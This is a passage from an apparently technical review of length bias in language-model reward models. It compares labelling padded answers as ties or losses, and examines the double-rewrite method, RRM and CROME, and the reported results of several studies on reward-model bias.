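The κ of 0.25 sounds worse than it is. Two annotators who each accepted 81.8% of the rewrites at random would agree about 70% of the time, and a κ of 0.25 would correspond to about 78% agreement. They would agree that most rewrites were acceptable but often disagree about which ones were not. The annotators judged rewritten claims rather than padded answers, so the 81.8% doesn't estimate how often padding is acceptable. Still, it makes the 0.4% failure rate that Kim and colleagues' filter would imply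 look optimistic.

High agreement between people and a filter doesn't prove that the padding added only length, either. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 96.9% to 98.0% agreement between people and its filter on 1,072 pairs of questions, but points out that this doesn't measure how often people agree with each other. A developer needs both figures, because a filter can't be more reliable than the human judgements used to test it.

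Annotators can check a random sample instead of the whole dataset. If they check 300 pairs and find no faults, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs are faulty, assuming the annotators would notice a fault. The developer should draw a separate sample for each padding family, since hedging or paraphrase could have a high failure rate even if the average across families is low.

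### Rewriting twice to cancel the editor's marks

A padded response can pass every check on its content and still differ from the base response in grammar, spelling or formatting, which can affect the reward. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the double-rewrite method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used in their tests. A language model lengthens a response and then shortens the result, so that both rewrites contain the incidental changes the model makes when it edits. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researcher subtracts the shorter one's score from the longer one's and averages this difference over many responses. If the original is already long, the language model shortens it first and then lengthens the result.

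Reber and colleagues tested the idea on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see" and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make the opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the error from single rewrites grew with the number of typos, but RATE's estimate, which compares two rewrites, stayed near zero.

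Their table of length examples shows why this matters for padding. It gives scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, for five short answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit.

| Topic of the answer | Original | Lengthened | Shortened again | Lengthened minus original | Lengthened minus shortened again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in shooting games | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.147 | +0.038 | +0.007 |
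| Solid-state drives | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Aluminium foil in the sun | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.104 | +0.017 | −0.009 |
| Industrialisation and communism | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.121 | +0.022 | +0.007 |
| Shaking limbs after stretching | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |

With single rewrites, the reward model scored the longer version higher in all five examples, by 0.026 on average. With double rewrites, it scored the longer version higher in three of the five, and the average difference was 0.001. The text that GPT-4o had lengthened and then shortened also scored higher than the original every time, so most of the gain seems to have come from rewriting rather than from length. Five examples are too few to establish the size of the effect, but they show that a single rewrite can make a reward model look biased towards length when it is mostly rewarding tidier prose.

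In their larger tests, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they used RATE than when they compared naturally long responses with naturally short ones. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They tested too few reward models to support that as a general conclusion, but their results are a good reason to distrust estimates that use unedited responses or single rewrites.

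RATE depends on two assumptions. The editor's side effects must follow the same pattern whether it is lengthening or shortening, and they must add to the reward independently of length, so that a typo lowers the reward as much in a long response as in a short one. The difference between the two rewrites' scores is the effect of length plus m₁ − m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the amounts that the side effects add to each score. Under these assumptions, m₁ − m₂ averages to zero.

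Correcting typos probably satisfies the first assumption, because GPT-4o does it whether it lengthens or shortens a response. Adding facts doesn't, because an editor tends to add them when lengthening and remove them when shortening. RATE would then count the value of those facts as an effect of length. Rewriting can also change how confident an answer sounds. In the original answer about foil, foil "will definitely" keep things from heating. The longer version keeps that wording, but the shortened version changes it to "can".

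A developer could also use the two rewrites as a training pair, which would make it harder for a reward model to lower its loss by recognising the editor's phrases. The extra cost is small, as Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But RATE's guarantee applies to an average over many responses, while a tie label applies to a single pair, so the developer would still have to check each pair for added facts, lost details and changes in confidence.

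## Should the padded response be labelled a tie or a loss?

After checking a padded pair, the developer has to label the padded response a tie or a loss. A tie label stops affecting the reward model once the two responses' scores are equal, but a loss label keeps widening the gap between them.

### What each label does to the scores

Let d be the padded response's score minus the base response's score, so d = r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y). If d is positive, the reward model prefers the padded response. A loss label makes the base response the winner, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss becomes:

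−log σ(−d)

A tie has no winner, so the developer counts it as half a win for each response:

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses this objective for its tie labels. The printed equation appears to have an extra minus sign, which would push the scores of tied responses apart. If the training code accepts only winners and losers, a developer can get the same effect by entering each tied pair twice, once in each order, and giving each copy half weight.

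The slope of an objective determines how strongly training pushes d up or down. The loss objective is log(1 + e^d), so its slope is e^d/(1 + e^d), which equals σ(d). The tie objective is the average of the loss objective and −log σ(d), which has slope σ(d) − 1, so the tie objective's slope is σ(d) − ½.

| d | Tie objective | Slope with a tie label | Loss objective | Slope with a loss label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
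| 2 | 1.127 | +0.381 | 2.127 | +0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | +0.500 |
| −2 | 1.127 | −0.381 | 0.127 | +0.119 |

A positive slope means that training lowers d. When the reward model scores the padded response two points higher, both labels reduce its lead, but the loss label's effect is more than twice as strong. When the scores are equal, the tie label has no effect, while the loss label still lowers d. When the padded response is two points behind, the tie label raises its relative score and the loss label lowers it further. Since σ(d) is positive for every d, the loss label keeps lowering d however far behind the padded response is. In practice, the gap stays finite because training ends or because other examples counteract the loss label.

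The toy reward model r = a·c + b·ℓ shows how this can become a penalty on length. The padded Jupiter answers had the same content as the base response and 27 more words, so d = 27b. A tie label is satisfied when b = 0. If loss labels drove d down to −2, b would be about −0.074 points per word. That penalty would also apply to useful words, so a 27-word explanation of how astronomers measured Jupiter's mass would raise the score only if its content was worth more than two points.

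A real reward model may be able to tell padding from explanation. Suppose its score had a third term, g·p, where p is the number of padding words. Each padding word would then change the score by b + g, and a loss label could lower that sum through g alone, without penalising explanations. But the third term also weakens the tie label. With b = 0.05 and g = −0.05, the reward model would give both responses in every tied pair the same score while still rewarding length in any text that it didn't recognise as padding.

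Tie labels also do little about small biases, because their slope is roughly d/4 near zero. The two answers about autumn leaves that FsfairX misjudged were 0.0156 points apart. At that gap, a tie label would have a slope of only 0.004, compared with 0.504 for a loss label. Even a gap that small decides best-of-N selection, so the safety margin that a loss label leaves is a practical reason to use one even if padding does no harm.

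### Is a padded answer worse, or just no better?

The main argument for a loss label is that padding wastes the reader's time. Someone who reads 240 words a minute spends 75 seconds on 300 words of padding, and may find it harder to locate the sentence they needed. A tie label gives the padded response no penalty for this.

A tie label also gives the policy no incentive to become more concise. If padding doesn't change the reward, reinforcement learning favours neither adding filler nor removing it. A policy that was wordy before reinforcement learning may therefore stay wordy, especially since the β penalty keeps it close to its starting point. A reward model trained with loss labels would score the shorter version higher.

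The main argument for a tie label is that it trains the reward model only to ignore length, whereas a loss label can teach it to penalize length in general. Loss labels also make the editor's mistakes more harmful. If the editor accidentally adds a useful fact, a tie label trains the reward model to give no credit for it, while a loss label trains the model to prefer the worse answer.

To study what people prefer, Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 100 response pairs for each of their five biases and collected three human judgements per pair, with "Tie" as an option. The length pairs answered one-sentence questions that users had put to chatbots, and GPT-4o had written both versions using the double-rewrite method. The researchers recruited fluent English speakers in the United States and United Kingdom through Prolific and required them to give a reason for each choice.

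After dropping ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues had 89 length pairs with a majority for one version. People preferred the longer version in 30 of these pairs (33.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 44%), while reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. People therefore favoured the shorter version by about two to one, which supports the view that padding usually makes an answer somewhat worse.

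Annotators often disagreed about individual pairs. The reported agreement rate was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔, which implies that only about 14 of the votes on the 89 pairs were unanimous. Three people tossing coins would all agree a quarter of the time, or on about 22 pairs. The comparison is slightly unfair because a third annotator could also vote for a tie, but it suggests that the majority verdict on any particular pair is not very reliable. The overall lean towards shorter answers is better evidence.

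These votes also don't measure the effect of pure padding, because the editing prompt did not forbid new information. If the longer versions contained more facts, people preferred the shorter ones anyway, and pure padding might have done even worse. On the other hand, a brief question may make people want a brief answer, so the result might not hold for requests that call for detail.

Some kinds of padding may please readers. In the same study, people chose the more agreeable, flattering version about half the time, but the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Although flattery isn't the same as filler, these results suggest that a friendly opening sentence and a clumsy redundant phrase may deserve different labels. A developer could test this by collecting votes separately for each padding family.

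### Labels between a tie and a loss

If people prefer the shorter version only about two times in three, neither a tie nor a loss describes their preferences well. One compromise is to mix the labels. Suppose that a share q of the padded pairs have loss labels and the rest have tie labels. The average slope is then:

(1 − q)(σ(d) − ½) + qσ(d) = σ(d) − (1 − q)/2

Training reaches its optimum d* when this slope is zero, so:

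σ(d*) = (1 − q)/2

With q = 0.2, σ(d*) = 0.4 and d* ≈ −0.41. The reward model would prefer the base response with a probability of 60%.

| Share of loss labels (q) | Probability of preferring the padded response | d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 25% | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0% | No finite value |

This result assumes that every pair has the same weight and the same d, that training reaches the optimum, and that no other data affect d. The single d is the most doubtful assumption. If every pair padded with repetition were labelled a loss and every pair padded with filler a tie, a reward model that could tell the two kinds of padding apart would score the filler responses the same as their base responses and push the scores of the repetitive ones down without limit. To get the compromise, the developer has to assign the labels at random within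 each padding family.

The table also shows that if 5% of pairs that deserved a tie were labelled losses instead, the optimum would move by only a tenth of a point. That is still more than six times the gap that determined the choice between the two answers about autumn leaves.

We can use the human votes to choose q. Majority voting exaggerates individual preferences, so the 33.7% figure is probably too low for a single reader. If each annotator independently chose the longer version with 39% probability, a majority of three would choose it about 34% of the time. A 39% preference corresponds to d* ≈ −0.45, or 22% loss labels among ties. This estimate is rough because it ignores tie votes and treats all pairs alike, but it is much closer to a tie than to an unlimited penalty.

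Another compromise is to label the padded response a loss but stop widening the score gap once it reaches a set margin. Kim and colleagues train with a hinge loss, max(0, 0.5 − r(chosen) + r(rejected)), which falls to zero once the winner leads by half a point. If a developer used it to compare a padded response with its own base response, the pair would stop affecting training once d fell to −0.5. The developer could then use the margin to specify how much worse the padding made the answer. But a fixed margin treats ten extra words the same as 300, so it might be better to increase the margin with the amount of padding.

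Older statistical models of paired comparisons include ties as a third possible outcome. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, the padded response wins with probability σ(d − η), the base response wins with probability σ(−d − η), and they tie with the remaining probability. The parameter η controls how large a difference has to be before people notice it. With η = 1, the probability of a tie is 46% at d = 0 and 22% at d = 2.

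Davidson's 1970 model gives a tie the probability ν/(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν), where a larger ν makes ties more common. In both models a tie is most likely when the scores are equal, so tie labels again pull d towards zero. The slope for a tie label in Davidson's model approaches σ(d) − ½ as ν approaches zero, so the half-win objective is a limiting case.

Models with an explicit tie outcome help when the labels come from people. They estimate separately how often people declare ties, so unlike the half-win objective, they can distinguish 100 annotators who all see no difference from 100 who split evenly between the two responses. If the developer labels every padded pair a tie by rule, the extra parameter for ties adds little.

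The right label may also depend on the prompt. A padded answer of four sentences should lose if the user asked for one sentence, but the longer answer may deserve to win if the user asked for at least 200 words. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* proposes a reward model that separates people's preferences about meaning from a prompt's requirements for length. Without that method, a developer can still leave prompts with explicit length requirements out of the padded pairs, or label those pairs by a separate rule.

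### Ties between irrelevant answers

None of the four published designs below labels a padded response a loss against its own base response. Two mainly use ties, and the other two compare the edited response with a different answer.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, create ties without editing any text. They start with ordinary preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response, and shuffle the dataset twice so that each prompt also receives four responses written for two other prompts. Three rules then determine the labels:

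- If both responses were written for the prompt, the original winner stays the winner.
- If only one was written for the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither was written for the prompt, the pair is a tie.

For example, the question about the largest planet might receive two answers about baking bread and two about tax returns. All six pairs of these off-topic answers are ties, however much the answers differ in length. Each of the two answers about planets also beats each of the four off-topic ones, which gives eight more pairs. The second rule assumes that the rejected answer about planets is still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it for that question.

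The extra pairs make length much less useful for predicting the winner. In an example dataset from Liu, Xiong and colleagues, the longer response wins 80% of the time, so a reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Among the eight added pairs with a winner, the on-topic answer is as likely to be shorter as longer. If a developer used all eight alongside the original pair, choosing the longer response would be right only about 53% of the time.

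But these ties don't guarantee that the reward model will ignore length when both answers are relevant. It could score every irrelevant answer zero and give longer relevant answers higher scores. Such a model would fit all six ties and all eight on-topic wins, but it would still favour length in the comparisons that matter, those between relevant answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that training on the extra pairs removes the influence of length and other artefacts on the preference. That holds only if the reward model treats length the same way for relevant and irrelevant answers.

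They also use a pairwise ranking model, which reads both responses together and gives the probability that the first is better. A tie then means a probability of 50% rather than two equal scores. The labelling rules would work for a reward model that scores one response at a time, but the results may not transfer exactly.

### CROME's neutral pairs

CROME, the training method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also labels pairs of irrelevant answers as ties. It takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Some pairs come from the original data, while others contain an answer and a version that a language model has rewritten to be better or worse. These edits often change the length too. For instance, a clearer explanation may be longer. The reward model then trains on the same change in length twice, once with a real difference in quality and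 once with a tie.

Since both answers are useless for the new question, the developer doesn't need to check whether they have the same content. Exceptions, such as a polite refusal that happens to suit a dangerous new question, should be rare. As with RRM, the weakness is that a reward model might ignore length only when an answer is irrelevant.

CROME's second construction produces ties between relevant answers. A language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its own style. If the preferred answer is concise and correct and the rejected one is long-winded and wrong, the rewrite would be long-winded and correct, and it would be labelled a tie with the preferred answer. This is close to a padded pair, except that the extra words come from the rejected answer's style instead of an instruction to add filler. The construction directly tests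 length among relevant answers, but it needs the content to match, and *Causal Rubrics* acknowledges that the match is imperfect.

In a third version from the same paper, a language model paraphrases an answer, and the paraphrase is labelled a tie with the original. Of the pairs in these four designs, this is the closest to a padded response labelled a tie with its own base response. The researchers warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content and may not reproduce the varied styles of the responses that a reward model scores in use. They chose irrelevant questions for their main method, which did best on RewardBench, but the rewritten rejected answers did best on a test of edits that preserve meaning.

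### Padding the answer that had already lost

Bharadwaj and colleagues label the padded response a loss without having to decide whether padding makes an answer worse. They pad the rejected response in an existing comparison and keep the original winner. If the rejected response was already worse and the padding adds nothing useful, the label remains correct whether padding is harmful or neutral.

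In the toy reward model, the winner's lead is aΔc + bΔℓ, where Δc is its advantage in content and Δℓ is its length minus the padded response's length. When the padded response is longer, Δℓ is negative, so training can increase the lead by raising a or lowering b. The pressure on length is therefore weaker than in a comparison with the base response, where the content is the same and only b affects the lead. The slope also shrinks as the lead grows, from 0.5 when the scores are equal to 0.12 when the better answer leads by two points.

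Padding helps only if it makes the rejected response longer than the winner, as it always does when the two start at the same length. If a 50-token rejected response grew to 100 tokens but the winner had 200, the winner would still be longer, and training on the pair would push b upwards.

This design doesn't rule out a general penalty on length. To reduce length bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned only on such pairs. If the padded response was always longer, a reward model could have fitted the whole set by preferring shorter text. In their tests, the trained reward models didn't go that far and still chose the longer version more often than people did. But when the researchers applied the same method to list formatting and flattery, where the reward models had not been more biased than people, disagreement with people rose slightly. They attribute this to overcorrection, though both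 increases were small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Labels from a flip test

Kim and colleagues replaced the original preference labels with rankings from a reference reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, which scored both responses in each comparison. A is the response with the higher score, and B is the other. A flip occurs when rewriting A or B to match the other's length reverses this ranking.

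They flagged a comparison as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites flipped the ranking, which was true of 23,651 comparisons (47.43%). From these, they kept only the rewrites that flipped the ranking, which gave 198,778 training pairs, or about eight per comparison. Each pair contains an edited response and an unedited answer, and is labelled according to the reversed ranking.

In their worked example, the reward model prefers A, the longer response. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to A′, which scores below B, so the training label favours B. This example contains no padding, but their definition of a flip also covers cases in which B overtakes A after the editor lengthens B. They keep those rewrites too, so a padded response can be the winner. The table lists the four possible cases.

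| Response the reward model first preferred | Edit that caused the flip | Winner in the training pair | Loser in the training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Shorten the longer one | Unedited shorter response | Shortened response |
| Longer | Pad the shorter one | Padded response | Unedited longer response |
| Shorter | Pad the shorter one | Unedited longer response | Padded response |
| Shorter | Shorten the longer one | Shortened response | Unedited shorter response |

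The last two cases can occur because Kim and colleagues selected comparisons in which the original label favoured the longer response, then replaced that label with the reward model's preference. A reward model with length bias will usually prefer the longer response, so padded winners are probably more common than padded losers. The total of 198,778 doesn't show how many pairs fall into each case.

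Labelling the padded response the winner makes sense if B had better content and lost only because it was short. Once the lengths match, the reward model can identify the better content. But the padded pairs then play a different role than they would with a tie or loss label. Δℓ is zero when the lengths match, so the label acts on a, the credit for content, and has no direct effect on b. Kim and colleagues argue that a reward model trained repeatedly on such pairs will come to rely on content and lose its sensitivity to length. That may happen in a network whose parameters affect both, but the toy model gives no reason to expect it.

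The diagnosis and the training data both exclude ties. However, the intended ranking is A″ < A′ = A < B, which treats A′ and A as tied. Here A″ is a version of A with worse content and the same length. The training pairs enforce A′ < B and A″ < A, but no pair compares A′ with A. A developer who wanted the reward model to learn that they are equal could add those pairs with tie labels. This would take little extra work because the rewrites already exist.

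The labels also depend heavily on the reference reward model. They match its ranking after the edit, so a reward model with identical scores would already rank every pair correctly. Under the hinge loss, it would learn only from pairs in which the winner led by less than half a point. If the reference reward model scored the content wrongly, or if GPT-4o-mini changed the content, the training label would include that error. A related reward model, also built on OpenLLaMA-3B, averaged 48.6% on RewardBench, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

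In the first two cases in the table, the new label also contradicts the original one, which favoured the longer response. The original label may have reflected length bias, or the longer response may have been better. A developer could find out by asking people to compare a few hundred of these pairs without telling them which response won before.

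## What do reward models learn from padded pairs?

Reward models trained on padded pairs lose much of their preference for long answers. It is less clear whether they judge content better, because a reward model that scores responses at random also has no preference for length. The results below come from fixed sets of responses, so they apply to the reward models and not to policies trained with them.

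### From favouring length to guessing

Kim and colleagues further trained a baseline reward model, built on OpenLLaMA-3B, on 412,286 pairs. Slightly under half of these pairs came from the flip test, in which a response was padded or trimmed to match its rival's length. The rest each consisted of a response and a version of it with about the same length but worse content.

The test for length bias used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. It included only comparisons in which the winning answer was at least two length bins shorter than the losing one. A reward model would score 100% on this test by always choosing the shorter answer, 0% by always choosing the longer one, and about 50% by guessing. The table shows this score next to the results on RewardBench, where guessing also gives about 50%. All figures are averages over three runs.

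| Reward model | Arena, shorter answer won | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.9% | 71.8% | 48.5% | 33.4% | 42.0% | 48.6% |
| Baseline, LoRA training | 24.8% | 73.2% | 49.6% | 33.2% | 42.7% | 49.7% |
| Baseline, full training | 49.3% | 49.1% | 51.0% | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| New reward model from OpenLLaMA-3B | 50.8% | 46.6% | 49.3% | 50.4% | 48.2% | 48.6% |

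The baseline reward model chose the longer answer in three out of four Arena comparisons. After full training, which updates all of the model's weights, the reward model did so about half the time. The RewardBench average also rose by two points, so Kim and colleagues conclude that they reduced length bias without harming general performance.

But the category scores suggest that the reward model was mostly guessing after training. Chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while Safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9% and Reasoning from 42.0% to 49.5%. All three ended near 50%, as we would expect if the model had lost a cue and gained nothing to replace it. For example, the right answer in many Safety comparisons is a refusal, which is usually short, so a model that favoured length would score below chance. It could reach 50% by losing that preference, without learning anything about safety.

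The reward model in the last row had no earlier training on preferences. Before training on padded pairs, it should have scored about 50% on both tests, and it still did after training on hundreds of thousands of them. The Arena test therefore can't show whether it learned anything from them. A matching test on comparisons that the longer answer won would help, because a reward model with good judgement would score well above 50% on both sets, while one that guessed would score about 50%.

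### Signs of better judgement

RewardBench-2, a harder version of RewardBench, asks the reward model to choose among four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues left out the category that tests ties and reported results for the other five.

| Category | Baseline | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 36.4% | 46.1% |
| Following precise instructions | 27.5% | 19.7% |
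| Mathematics | 35.0% | 24.4% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Focus (relevance to the question) | 23.8% | 19.9% |
| Average of these five scores | 29.3% | 27.6% |

After training, the overall score fell by 1.7 points, from 29.3% (the average of the baseline's five category scores) to 27.6%. The baseline's printed average is 25.0%, which would make the change a gain of 2.6 points. That figure is probably a mistake, because the printed averages for the other reward models agree with their category scores.

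The reward model's Factuality score is the best evidence that it learned something about content. The category has 475 prompts, so 46.1% is far too high to be due to chance, and the three runs all scored between 45% and 47%. Policies trained with this reward model also did better than policies trained with the baseline, which would be surprising if the reward model's scores were random.

Padding may not be responsible for the results, however. The pairs with worse content included answers in which GPT-4o-mini had replaced facts, and these could have taught the reward model to recognise factual errors directly. Kim and colleagues always trained on both kinds of pair together, and they didn't train a reward model on the same number of ordinary comparisons. We therefore can't tell how much of any change came from padding, from the content edits or from further training of any kind.

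### Why did LoRA training change so little?

LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by freezing a model's original weights and adjusting small matrices added to them. With LoRA, the baseline's Arena score stayed at about 25%, though the training data were the same. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial training.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also used LoRA, with matrices of the same rank, and needed only 1,000 padded examples to change how often reward models preferred longer answers. The two studies used different reward models and different pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues padded the losing response, which discourages a reward model from giving credit for length, while Kim and colleagues made both responses the same length, which in the toy model affects only the credit for content.

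If that is why the results differed, full training may have removed the length preference as a side effect of changing the whole network, while LoRA training left most of the network's existing behavior in place. This is only a guess. The three LoRA runs also have identical scores to three decimal places, unlike the full-training runs, so they may be three evaluations of one trained model.

### Skew and miscalibration

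Bharadwaj and colleagues measured bias with two numbers. Each test pair contains a response and a version that GPT-4o has edited, for instance to make it longer. Let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model scores the edited version of pair i higher and 0 if it doesn't. Let hᵢ be 1 if most annotators preferred the edited version and 0 if they preferred the other one. Over N pairs:

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

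Skew is how often the reward model prefers the edited version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. (In statistics, calibration usually means that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, but here miscalibration is simply disagreement.)

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them often. Suppose that, out of three pairs, people prefer the longer version only in the first and the reward model scores it higher only in the second. Both have a skew of 33%, but they disagree on two of the three pairs, so miscalibration is 67%. Skew therefore shows whether a reward model favors longer versions as often as people do, while miscalibration also depends on whether it favors them in the same pairs.

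For the length pairs, human skew was 33.7%. A reward model that always chose the shorter version would have a skew of zero and a miscalibration of 33.7%, which is better than the 50% expected from choosing at random. So a low miscalibration can come from a crude preference for short text.

### Less preference for length, but little more agreement with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Average miscalibration across the five biases fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table gives the change for each bias in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

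| Bias | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.8 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.1 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Vagueness and jargon account for the whole improvement in average miscalibration, and length contributed little. Miscalibration rose for list formatting (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%), which Bharadwaj and colleagues call overcorrection.

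For length, skew fell by 15.2 points but miscalibration fell by only 3.4. Across the 89 length pairs with a clear human majority, each reward model switched from the longer to the shorter version in about 13 or 14 pairs on average, but disagreed with people in only about three fewer. If no pair switched in the opposite direction, about eight of the switches made the reward model agree with people and about five made it disagree.

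That is a success rate of about 61%. People preferred the shorter version in 66% of all pairs, so switching pairs at random would have done about as well, provided the reward model's original choices were unrelated to people's. The training seems to have made the model favor shorter text in general rather than taught it to tell which longer answers were worse.

These numbers are small, and the confidence interval for miscalibration includes both a large improvement and a moderate deterioration. The interval is probably too wide, because it treats the scores before and after training as coming from different pairs, when the reward models scored the same pairs both times. But a narrower interval might still include zero.

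Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models on 500 examples each of length, jargon and vagueness. Length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% and length miscalibration fell by 3.6 points, almost exactly the same as with 1,000 length examples alone. The limited improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to too few examples, unless the jargon and vagueness examples made up for having 500 fewer length examples.

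### Why did vagueness improve more?

The vagueness edits remove specific information, so they can teach a reward model something about content, whereas padding is supposed to leave the information unchanged.

The human votes were also more consistent for vagueness, with an agreement rate of 85.7%, than for length, with 71.9%. When a two-to-one vote could easily have gone the other way, even a perfect model of the average reader would disagree with many of the recorded majorities. This limits how far training can reduce miscalibration for length.

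The vagueness votes, though, came from three of the researchers, who judged these pairs themselves instead of recruiting annotators because many of the questions were about research on language processing. They knew that the study treated vagueness as a fault, so they may have agreed with one another, and with a reward model trained to penalise vagueness, more than outside experts would have.

The length test was also very close to the training data, because GPT-4o lengthened the responses in both, following the same one-line instruction. The double-rewrite method hides GPT-4o's general style, but a reward model could still recognise how GPT-4o lengthens an answer. A better test would use another editor or a padding family absent from training.

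Like Kim and colleagues' study, this one did not include a comparison with reward models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. A thousand extra examples is little data for models that had already trained on a large preference dataset, so the quantity alone seems unlikely to have reduced skew by 15 points. But some of the change could come from the original responses in the new pairs rather than the padding.

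### What did shuffled answers teach?

RRM, Liu and colleagues' method that uses answers to other prompts, shows how much a reward model can gain without edited text. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already tried a similar idea in *A Long Way to Go*, adding pairs in which a random answer loses. They also tried length balancing, which adjusts the training data so that longer and shorter answers win about equally often.

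RRM creates 14 extra pairs from each original comparison, many of them too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first and ran it on a random half of the extra pairs. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability differed from the correct one by at least 20 percentage points. The correct probability for a tie is 50%, so they kept a tie only if the model gave one of the irrelevant answers a probability of at least 70%. This selects the ties in which the model scored one answer clearly higher because of something other than relevance, such as length.

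The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. For Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Chat Hard improved most, from 51.54% to 65.57%, and Safety rose from 78.54% to 83.90%. Reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the average rose only from 71.01% to 72.25%.

The reward model trained with RRM made more than three times as many updates as the ordinary one. That probably doesn't explain the gain, since Liu and colleagues found that reward models did best after a single pass through the data. The extra pairs also contain no new answers or human votes. The improvement more likely comes from how RRM combines the existing answers.

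It is less certain that the improvement has much to do with length. Chat Hard includes trick comparisons in which a polished answer doesn't follow the instruction. RRM gives the reward model a lot of practice rejecting answers that don't fit the prompt, so it could do better on these comparisons without becoming less sensitive to length. In the original training data, the longer answer won about 60% of comparisons. Shuffling made the two outcomes more balanced, but that doesn't show what the reward model learned.

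Liu and colleagues also tested a filler phrase by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the winning responses. They trained one reward model on this data in the ordinary way and another with RRM. They then took samples from Gemma-2-9B and added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random. Each reward model chose the best of 8 or 64 samples. The ordinary model chose responses with the phrase more often than the RRM model did.

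This is good evidence that RRM can weaken a preference for one fixed phrase, because the researchers planted that preference themselves. Shuffling works well here because a response with the phrase can now lose to an on-topic response without it. A natural preference for length could be harder to remove, since length, unlike the planted phrase, often comes with useful content.

### Do tie labels help?

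CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combines ties with pairs in which a language model has made an answer better or worse. The researchers compared CROME with ordinary training and RRM, using UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, for all three. The table gives RewardBench results for the reward models that score one response at a time.

| Base model | Average, ordinary | Average, RRM | Average, CROME | Chat Hard, ordinary | Chat Hard, RRM | Chat Hard, CROME |
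|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73% | 78.20% | 80.81% | 46.27% | 59.65% | 58.66% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.52% | 66.95% | 72.45% | 38.27% | 49.34% | 53.62% |

CROME had the best average with every base model. For Gemma-2-9B, its two-point advantage over RRM came mainly from Safety, where CROME scored 84.05% and RRM scored 73.13%. It did worse than RRM on Chat and Chat Hard. The large gain on Safety probably comes more from the pairs that teach differences in quality than from the ties.

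The researchers tested these components separately by training one version without ties and others with each of the three kinds of tie described earlier (irrelevant answers, paraphrases and rewritten rejected answers). Every version with ties did better than the version without them. Tie labels on rewritten text therefore seem to help, and this comparison is the closest evidence to a direct test of that. But adding ties also changes the amount and mix of training data, so an equally large set of other pairs might have produced some of the gain.

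The tests included reWordBench, which transforms prompts and answers in 23 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some paraphrase the text, while others add irrelevant text, comments or code. When Gemma-3-27B did the editing for CROME, the ordinary reward model averaged 59.97% on this test, RRM 64.68% and CROME 67.90%. RRM improved on the ordinary model by more than half as much as CROME did, without rewriting any text.

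An average over 23 transformations doesn't show what happened to length bias. A reward model could become much less sensitive to odd punctuation and still favor long answers just as much. Isolating the effect of padding would require adding filler, repetition and the other families one at a time and reporting how much each changes the score, which none of the four studies did.

### Methods that leave the text alone

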